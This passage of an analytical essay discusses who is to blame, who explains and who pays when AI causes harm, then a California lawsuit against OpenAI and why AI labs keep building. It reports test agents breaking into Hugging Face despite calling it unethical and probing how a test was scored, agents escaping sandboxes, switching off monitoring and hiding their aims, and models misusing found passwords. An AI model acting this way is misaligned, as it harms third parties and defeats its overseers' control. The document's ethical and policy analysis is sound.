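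The problem gets worse as machines get better. Suppose a machine reads 99% of scans correctly, a radiologist reads 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 11% of scans, and the machine will be right in 11 out of every 12 disagreements. If the radiologist always insists on her own reading, she will introduce 11 errors for each one she corrects. A sensible hospital will therefore tell her to follow the machine unless she has a special reason not to. She can still overrule it but has no way of knowing when she should, so it would be unfair to blame her when she follows it and it is wrong.

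A doctor who checks a machine's reading of a cancer scan can still be useful if she has information the machine lacks, such as that the scan belongs to another patient. She can also rely on the machine's past record, since doctors eventually find out which patients had cancer. An official who has to approve a superintelligence's plan for the economy would have neither advantage, because he could not follow the reasoning and would have no record of similar plans to check.

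People may blame a machine's operator for harm he did not choose. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator may likewise take the blame that would otherwise reach the company that designed the system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. A light on their control panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it had stuck open.

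In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down instead of at the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was certainly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that hardly ever needed her, and people are bad at that kind of work.

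### Blame, explanation, payment and prevention

Blame is only one of the things people want after an accident. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame from the duty to explain what you did and the duty to prevent harm. It divides the duty to explain into an everyday duty and a stricter one for public officials. The duty to pay compensation is separate too, because you can owe someone money without being to blame.

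The gap in explanation is probably the widest. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient why it found cancer, and its designers may not know either. Some of this gap has causes unrelated to how neural networks work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

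Payment is the easiest gap to close, at least for harms that somebody can afford. A legislature can simply decide who pays.

People still have a duty to prevent harm when a machine is unpredictable, and if anything, that duty becomes more demanding. But they may fail to recognize this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is someone else's job.

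Whether there is a gap in blame is much more controversial.

### Blame for the release

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine. That may be true, but flexibility alone does not tell us whom to blame for bombing the prisoners.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes a more precise objection using the case of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame. Königs concludes that a machine's independence never excuses carelessness or malice. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps therefore has to say which behaviour it does excuse, and he thinks they have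 not done so.

The best answer to Matthias is that a developer that knowingly releases an unpredictable system can foresee that there will be harms, even if it does not foresee the particular ones, and it controls the decision to release. Matthias partly admits this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

But blaming a developer for releasing a machine is not quite the same as blaming it for the harm the machine does. A developer that takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone does the same wrong whether or not anybody dies. If somebody dies, the family may feel that blaming the developer for taking a small risk is much less than they are owed.

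In other cases, the release was justified. Suppose a company takes every known precaution, and its self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths. The remaining deaths will include people whom a human driver would have avoided hitting. This seems to be the kind of case Königs asks for. He would presumably reply that it is nothing to worry about, since the company had every reason to be careful and was. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions.

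Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. This is true, but it hardly helps a developer. If no one knows what precautions would make a superintelligence safe enough, a developer that releases one cannot claim to have taken them. Developers also need a stronger justification for releasing a dangerous machine when it is poorly understood.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, a reply to Königs, Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is largely a dispute about words. If "gap" has to mean something troubling, Königs can say that the self-driving cars cause accidents but leave no gap.

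Kiener (2025) argues instead that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Schulzke similarly answers Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command. This seems right about most real accidents, but if 400 people each contributed a little, each of them can blame the others.

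Some responsibility gaps might even be welcome, as Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever she picks, and letting a machine choose might spare her the guilt. Norbert Wiener worried about people who wanted machines to make dangerous decisions so that they could avoid guilt. Unlike the doctor, a general who starts a war has usually created the choice he faces.

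### Could the machine be responsible?

In one respect, the agents that broke into Hugging Face came closer than any person did to meeting the two classic conditions for responsibility. Many wrote that the attack was unethical but joined it anyway. At least one refused, which suggests that the others could have refused too.

But it is unclear what blaming machines would achieve. A model that writes that something is unethical may understand no more than a child repeating a rule. Developers can retrain a model to behave better, but this is closer to repairing it than to punishing it. Sparrow adds that if machines could suffer in the way punishment requires, we would have to worry about harming them too, and armies would have much less reason to send them to war in place of people.

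A machine would not have to feel anything to be a legal person. A company is a legal person, and it can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. This could help victims. Someone hit by a self-driving car could sue the car, which would have its own insurance, without having to find out whether the carmaker, the software company or the supplier of the maps was at fault.

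The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose by fighting people, and so a reason to cooperate. This assumes that the systems want things money can buy and expect to do worse by taking them than by trading for them. That might hold for machines about as powerful as people, but it looks doubtful for a superintelligence.

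More than 150 experts signed an open letter in 2018 against the European Parliament's idea of making machines legal persons. The main danger is that companies would use these "electronic persons" to avoid liability. A developer could give its robot a few thousand euros, send it out to do something risky and let it go bankrupt. Companies already do this with subsidiaries, but a subsidiary at least has directors, whom a court can sometimes punish. It would also be hard to decide what counted as one person. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly all ran on the same model, and most had probably stopped running before anyone could have sued them. Making machines legal persons would be reasonable only if the people behind them stayed liable for whatever the machines could not pay.

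### Who pays?

Under the law of negligence, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm that the precaution would have prevented, and *L* is the size of that harm. If a $10,000 fence would have prevented a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 million accident, the defendant should have built the fence, because the risk was worth $50,000.

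Negligence is hard to apply when nobody knows what precaution the developer should have taken. If no known precaution would have stopped a model from misbehaving, a court may decide that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim gets nothing. The court could ask whether the developer should have released the model at all, but courts usually look at how carefully a defendant did something and seldom ask whether it was worth doing.

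Strict liability avoids this problem because the defendant has to pay however careful it was. Courts have long applied it to people who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite. It also gives a company a reason to ask whether an activity is worth doing at all, though it may keep some useful products from being made. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed on June 1, 2026, relies on both negligence and strict liability, as PPC Land (2026) reports. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless conduct.

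Neither rule works if a disaster leaves no one alive to sue, or if it costs more than the company has. A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, whether it destroys a city or a continent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid destroying the continent.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer had been risking a disaster too large to insure against. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which averages out to $100 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $5 million accident first. If courts would add $1 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, the developer's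 average penalty is also $100 million, so it has to take the whole risk into account before it releases the model.

The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to know the 1 in 100,000 figure. Even Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI varied partly with his mood, and a jury listening to rival experts is unlikely to do better. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, whereas in this example they are 200 times the compensation.

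Weil's scheme also depends on small accidents coming first. If a machine behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect, there would be no small accident for a court to punish. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would at least make someone examine the risks before a release. But no insurer could cover extinction either, so only rules that apply beforehand can address that risk.

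The European Union has been moving towards liability without fault. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software, including AI systems. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning, so it would be a poor defence to say that the product had changed its own settings.

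The directive leaves part of Matthias's gap open, however. In most countries, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so Matthias's executive would get nothing for his missed meeting.

### California's case against OpenAI

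On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody at the company chose the break-in, but his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

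California essentially treats OpenAI as Königs's careless engineer. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said, as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. OpenAI could answer that the details were astonishing. One METR investigator titled his account "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", and few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together to find out how a test was scored. But someone who leaves a tiger's cage open can be blamed without having foreseen whom it would bite. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those cases came before July, the company will have difficulty claiming that it had no warning.

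An OpenAI spokesman said California's suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Singling OpenAI out may be unfair, but the spokesman's point helps California's case, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab has identified.

If OpenAI was careless, someone is to blame, though it remains unclear who. The complaint names two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants. The engineer who set up the test, the manager who wanted it done quickly and the executive who decided how much to spend on monitoring may all be partly to blame.

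The two sides disagree most directly about the duty to explain. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has cooperated with the attorney general. A judge can order a company to produce documents, but not an explanation that nobody has. METR never learned why so many of the agents stopped at once, and OpenAI may not know either.

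Payment is a smaller part of the case than one might expect. California seeks civil penalties and any profits from the practices it objects to, but the complaint's title does not mention damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover its losses. Penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The profits would be hard to calculate because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

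The suit mainly aims to prevent harm. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category that covers harms such as a factory poisoning a river, and he wants a judge to order the company to change how it works. The judge would not have to wait for a worse accident to do so. He says in the complaint that people who use computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

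The judge would still have to decide what a safe experiment looks like. The safety filters that OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, which it could hardly have done with the filters on. Ordering stronger isolation and constant monitoring would make more sense than requiring the filters, although OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to switch monitoring off.

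## Why do companies that warn of these outcomes build the machines?

OpenAI's spokesman was right that every major developer has identified the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on building more capable models. The reasons they give date from before any of them had a product.

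### The first warnings

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, though he thought careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. Two years later he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered germs. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out soon after it reached human level, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

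In February 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On May 25 he emailed Elon Musk to say that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

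About three months after calling the technology the greatest threat to humanity, Altman proposed building it. He relied on two premises, that somebody would build it and that it mattered who did, and offered little evidence for either. However, he promised that the project would support regulation, and in June he proposed making safety a "first-class requirement".

### OpenAI and the fear of a single owner

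Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They worried about machines escaping control, but also about one company or person controlling AGI. The second worry soon arose within OpenAI itself. In September 2017, when Musk was seeking control of a planned for-profit arm, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same letter, he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

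Musk left the board in February 2018. Two months later, OpenAI made an unusual promise in its Charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise addresses a serious problem, since two careful companies racing each other may both become careless. But it does little to restrain OpenAI, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. By September 2026 the media scholar Dave Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay discussed below), and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could say that Anthropic was more than two years from AGI, or that Anthropic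 did not share its values.

The Charter also supplied a third premise, that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building the technology at all. One was that it would lead to a much better world. The other was that stopping it would be risky and difficult, since that would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

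OpenAI still warns, as it did when it was a small non-profit, that AI could end up under a single owner's control. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes the company principles of April 2026, in which Altman wrote that power could end up with "a small handful of companies" or with people in general. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI adds that governments and individuals should not hold too much power either. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in his own name, considers such concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI. His reasoning in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) is similar to Drago and Laine's about the intelligence curse.

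OpenAI is plainly one of the small handful. It answers that it sells its models to anyone. This spreads their usefulness, but the company keeps control over them because it can alter or withdraw a model whenever it likes.

### Anthropic's calculated bet

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. The company explained its reasoning in a March 2023 essay, "Core Views on AI Safety," which argues that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well and that some of the worst problems may appear only in models close to human ability. A laboratory that wants to study those problems therefore needs the largest models, and these cost so much that it also needs customers.

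The essay considers what Anthropic should do if alignment turns out to be easy, hard or practically impossible. In the last case, the company would collect evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could try to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The essay also says that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and came to dominate the market.

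The research argument is fairly good, but it doesn't justify everything Anthropic now does. Researchers could learn a great deal about how large models go wrong from models slightly behind the best ones, without selling the best model. Anthropic needs a further reason for trying to lead, and it gives one in its constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how Claude should think and behave. The constitution calls building a possibly very dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers who care about safety at the front than leave the lead to others. The constitution also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

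In the same month, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, but he accepted that denying chips to autocracies might gain some time.

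By September, Amodei had largely changed his mind about slowing. He wrote "We must slow the pace" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing AI's growing part in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

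Amodei also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but legislatures could also have used three more years, and Amodei now lists public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

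In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### Other developers

Of these companies, Google DeepMind puts the most emphasis on AI's benefits. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. He has said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more of that kind of science first. In January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support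 a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so.

AlphaFold is an awkward example to use in arguing for AGI, because it is a specialised program that works only on biology. If such programs could deliver most of the cures, people could have those cures without a general machine. Hassabis could answer that general models have since solved problems in mathematics that no specialised program had.

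Meta has warned least of these outcomes and has never claimed to be building something that might kill everyone, so it has less to explain. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the idea of extinction as nonsense. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He said other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. He mentioned new safety concerns in about two sentences.

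Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says he has a different aim from his rivals. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes the team he set up in November 2025 to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays in the service of people. He favours systems built for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, over a single one that can do anything, and says Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. The position is attractive, and Microsoft gives up little by taking it, since it also owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

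Musk's case for xAI is the bleakest. In 2014 he compared building AI to summoning a demon. In March 2023 he registered xAI and, later that month, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. When he launched the company in July, he said he would pause AI development if he could but did not think it realistic. He hopes that an AI that seeks truth above all will find people too interesting to destroy. Being interesting may not protect people, though, since scientists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. At the launch of a new model in 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that he had more or less accepted that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it.

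### Four premises

Apart from Meta, which hardly needs it, these companies use parts of the same argument:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever any one company does.
2. It matters a great deal who leads.
3. A company that leads can influence how safely others build and what rules governments make.
4. The benefits are too large to give up.

The table is a rough guide to which developers lean on which premise in public.

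| Developer | Coming anyway | Matters who leads | Leading gives influence | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2015 | Yes, to stop a few people from holding all the power | Yes, in the 2018 Charter | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, careful companies and democracies | Its main reason | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, since Hassabis would join a pause by everyone | Somewhat | Somewhat | Its main reason |
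| Meta | Mostly assumes it | Yes, individuals over central planners | Little | Its main reason |
| Microsoft | Suleyman rejects talk of a race | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, especially medicine |
| xAI | Its main reason | Yes, someone other than its rivals | Little | Yes |

The first and fourth premises sit oddly together. If somebody else will build the machines anyway, the cures will arrive anyway too, and a company that stays out of the race deprives nobody of them. The benefits are an argument against a worldwide ban. Inevitability is an argument against one company's giving up. Amodei keeps the two apart when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, but companies often run them together. (The next section examines whether inevitability would excuse anyone.)

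The companies cannot all be right that the technology is safer in their own hands. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk left OpenAI too and later started xAI. Each group believed it would develop the technology more safely than the people it had just been working with or against. They may have been sincere, and one may even have been correct, but each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

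Whether that matters depends on the third premise. Suppose the existing developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if one of them builds superintelligence first, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of being first, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. But the extra competition makes everyone hurry. If haste adds 4 percentage points to each company's risk, the total rises to almost 21%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. The newcomer can still reduce the overall risk if its example makes its rivals more careful.

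Amodei calls this influence by example the "Race to the Top". He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few people do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

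There is some evidence that good practices spread between AI companies, though so far they have spread most easily when companies had to give up little to adopt them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But after ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a rival chatbot within months. And in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, partly because its rivals were continuing anyway.

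### OpenAI's pauses and its proposal

In late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took the expensive step of stopping training of its most capable models for two weeks, which it announced on August 18. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources towards safety.

Despite OpenAI's improvements, on September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models for the second time in under three months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that this was the first escape the company had reported since announcing its new controls. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

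OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It was the second time that summer that the company had stopped its most important work, and the pause presumably did set it back. But the pause followed an incident that would have been hard to ignore, because governments and the press were already investigating earlier ones. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to save capacity, at about the time Altman raised with his staff the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. A company gives up less by pausing when it is short of computing power, at least if it can use the idle machines to serve paying customers.

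On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up that control, but they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

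*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants all developers to share these limits so that careful ones do not fall behind.

The authors suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a text and, before each word, gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity is

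(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower is better. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

Perplexity is a poor measure of capability "relative to people", though it is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models, so by this measure machines passed us years ago. Perplexity also leaves out much of what made the July agents dangerous. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, give it tools, and may run thousands of copies at once. None of this necessarily improves its perplexity on ordinary prose. OpenAI partly allows for this by tying the first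 threshold to people's ability to keep track of how models behave.

The larger gaps are political. Constantin points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until somebody settles those questions, no developer, including OpenAI, has to do anything differently. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares the announcement to a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and sarcastically wishes someone could do something about the pace of AI. The sarcasm is slightly unfair to Altman, who had just stopped training twice, though he restarted it both times.

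### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must describe everything that might seriously hurt its business. Anthropic filed its description on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's was when Meta went public.

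The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that some people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also describes how control could slip away in practice:

- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or the training of its successors.
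- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- Four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no sign that the models had aims beyond the task.
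- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the filing's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever made by a company going public. They are less surprising given that lawyers write such documents and list every danger they can think of, because investors who have been warned will find it harder to sue. The filing therefore treats these dangers mainly as threats to the share price. Anthropic warns that if models improve too fast for it to make them safe, the resulting accidents, new regulation or damage to its reputation could harm its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the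 public.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the filing's tone too calm. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Journalists used to ordinary filings were struck by how much it disclosed, but Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. A reader of the risk factors would hardly guess that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

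Mowshowitz's most important finding is that Anthropic, in its filing, presents AI that helps build better AI as central to its business and says it will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had named this process, recursive self-improvement, as his first reason for slowing down. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, some of it regardless of customer demand. That would make a long pause painful but not impossible, since the company could keep selling its existing models.

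Anthropic's legal structure at least permits it to stop building AI. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to serve its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must also weigh the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz says that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would have trouble overruling Amodei whether he wanted to stop because he thought safe AI was impossible or to continue because he wrongly thought it was safe.

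Five weeks after filing, Anthropic did slow down a little. Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

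Six weeks was a bigger sacrifice than OpenAI's 11 days, but a small one compared with what some researchers want. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he calls for companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

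### Do they mean it?

Critics give three explanations for why companies talk up the dangers of their own products. The simplest is that the warnings are advertising, since a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. Quartz remarked that Amodei's January essay reads partly as "a positioning statement", and Ortutay observes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and its promise is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Businesses also like to buy from a supplier that seems careful.

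LeCun preferred the second explanation. In 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of frightening governments into rules that would protect big companies from smaller ones and from freely available models. Large companies have used regulation that way before, but the response to a 2024 California bill fits this explanation poorly. The bill would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

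The third explanation is that the companies' leaders want power. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that Altman and Amodei want to turn themselves into digital "posthumans" and need a superintelligence to do it. Torres points out that Altman once planned to let people around the world elect representatives to a board governing OpenAI, but never did. Torres also argues that if a fertiliser company announced that its new compound might blow up and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would arrest its chief executive, and asks why they leave Amodei alone.

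The comparison with fertiliser is strong, and the developers' only possible answer is that rivals would otherwise make the same compound less carefully. Torres is less convincing about motives. Someone can be interested in uploading their mind without building AI mainly for that reason. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, has a more ordinary reason to want faster medical progress.

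These explanations also conflict with one another. The view that the warnings are advertising assumes that the executives do not really believe them, whereas Torres's charge of tyranny is serious largely because they do.

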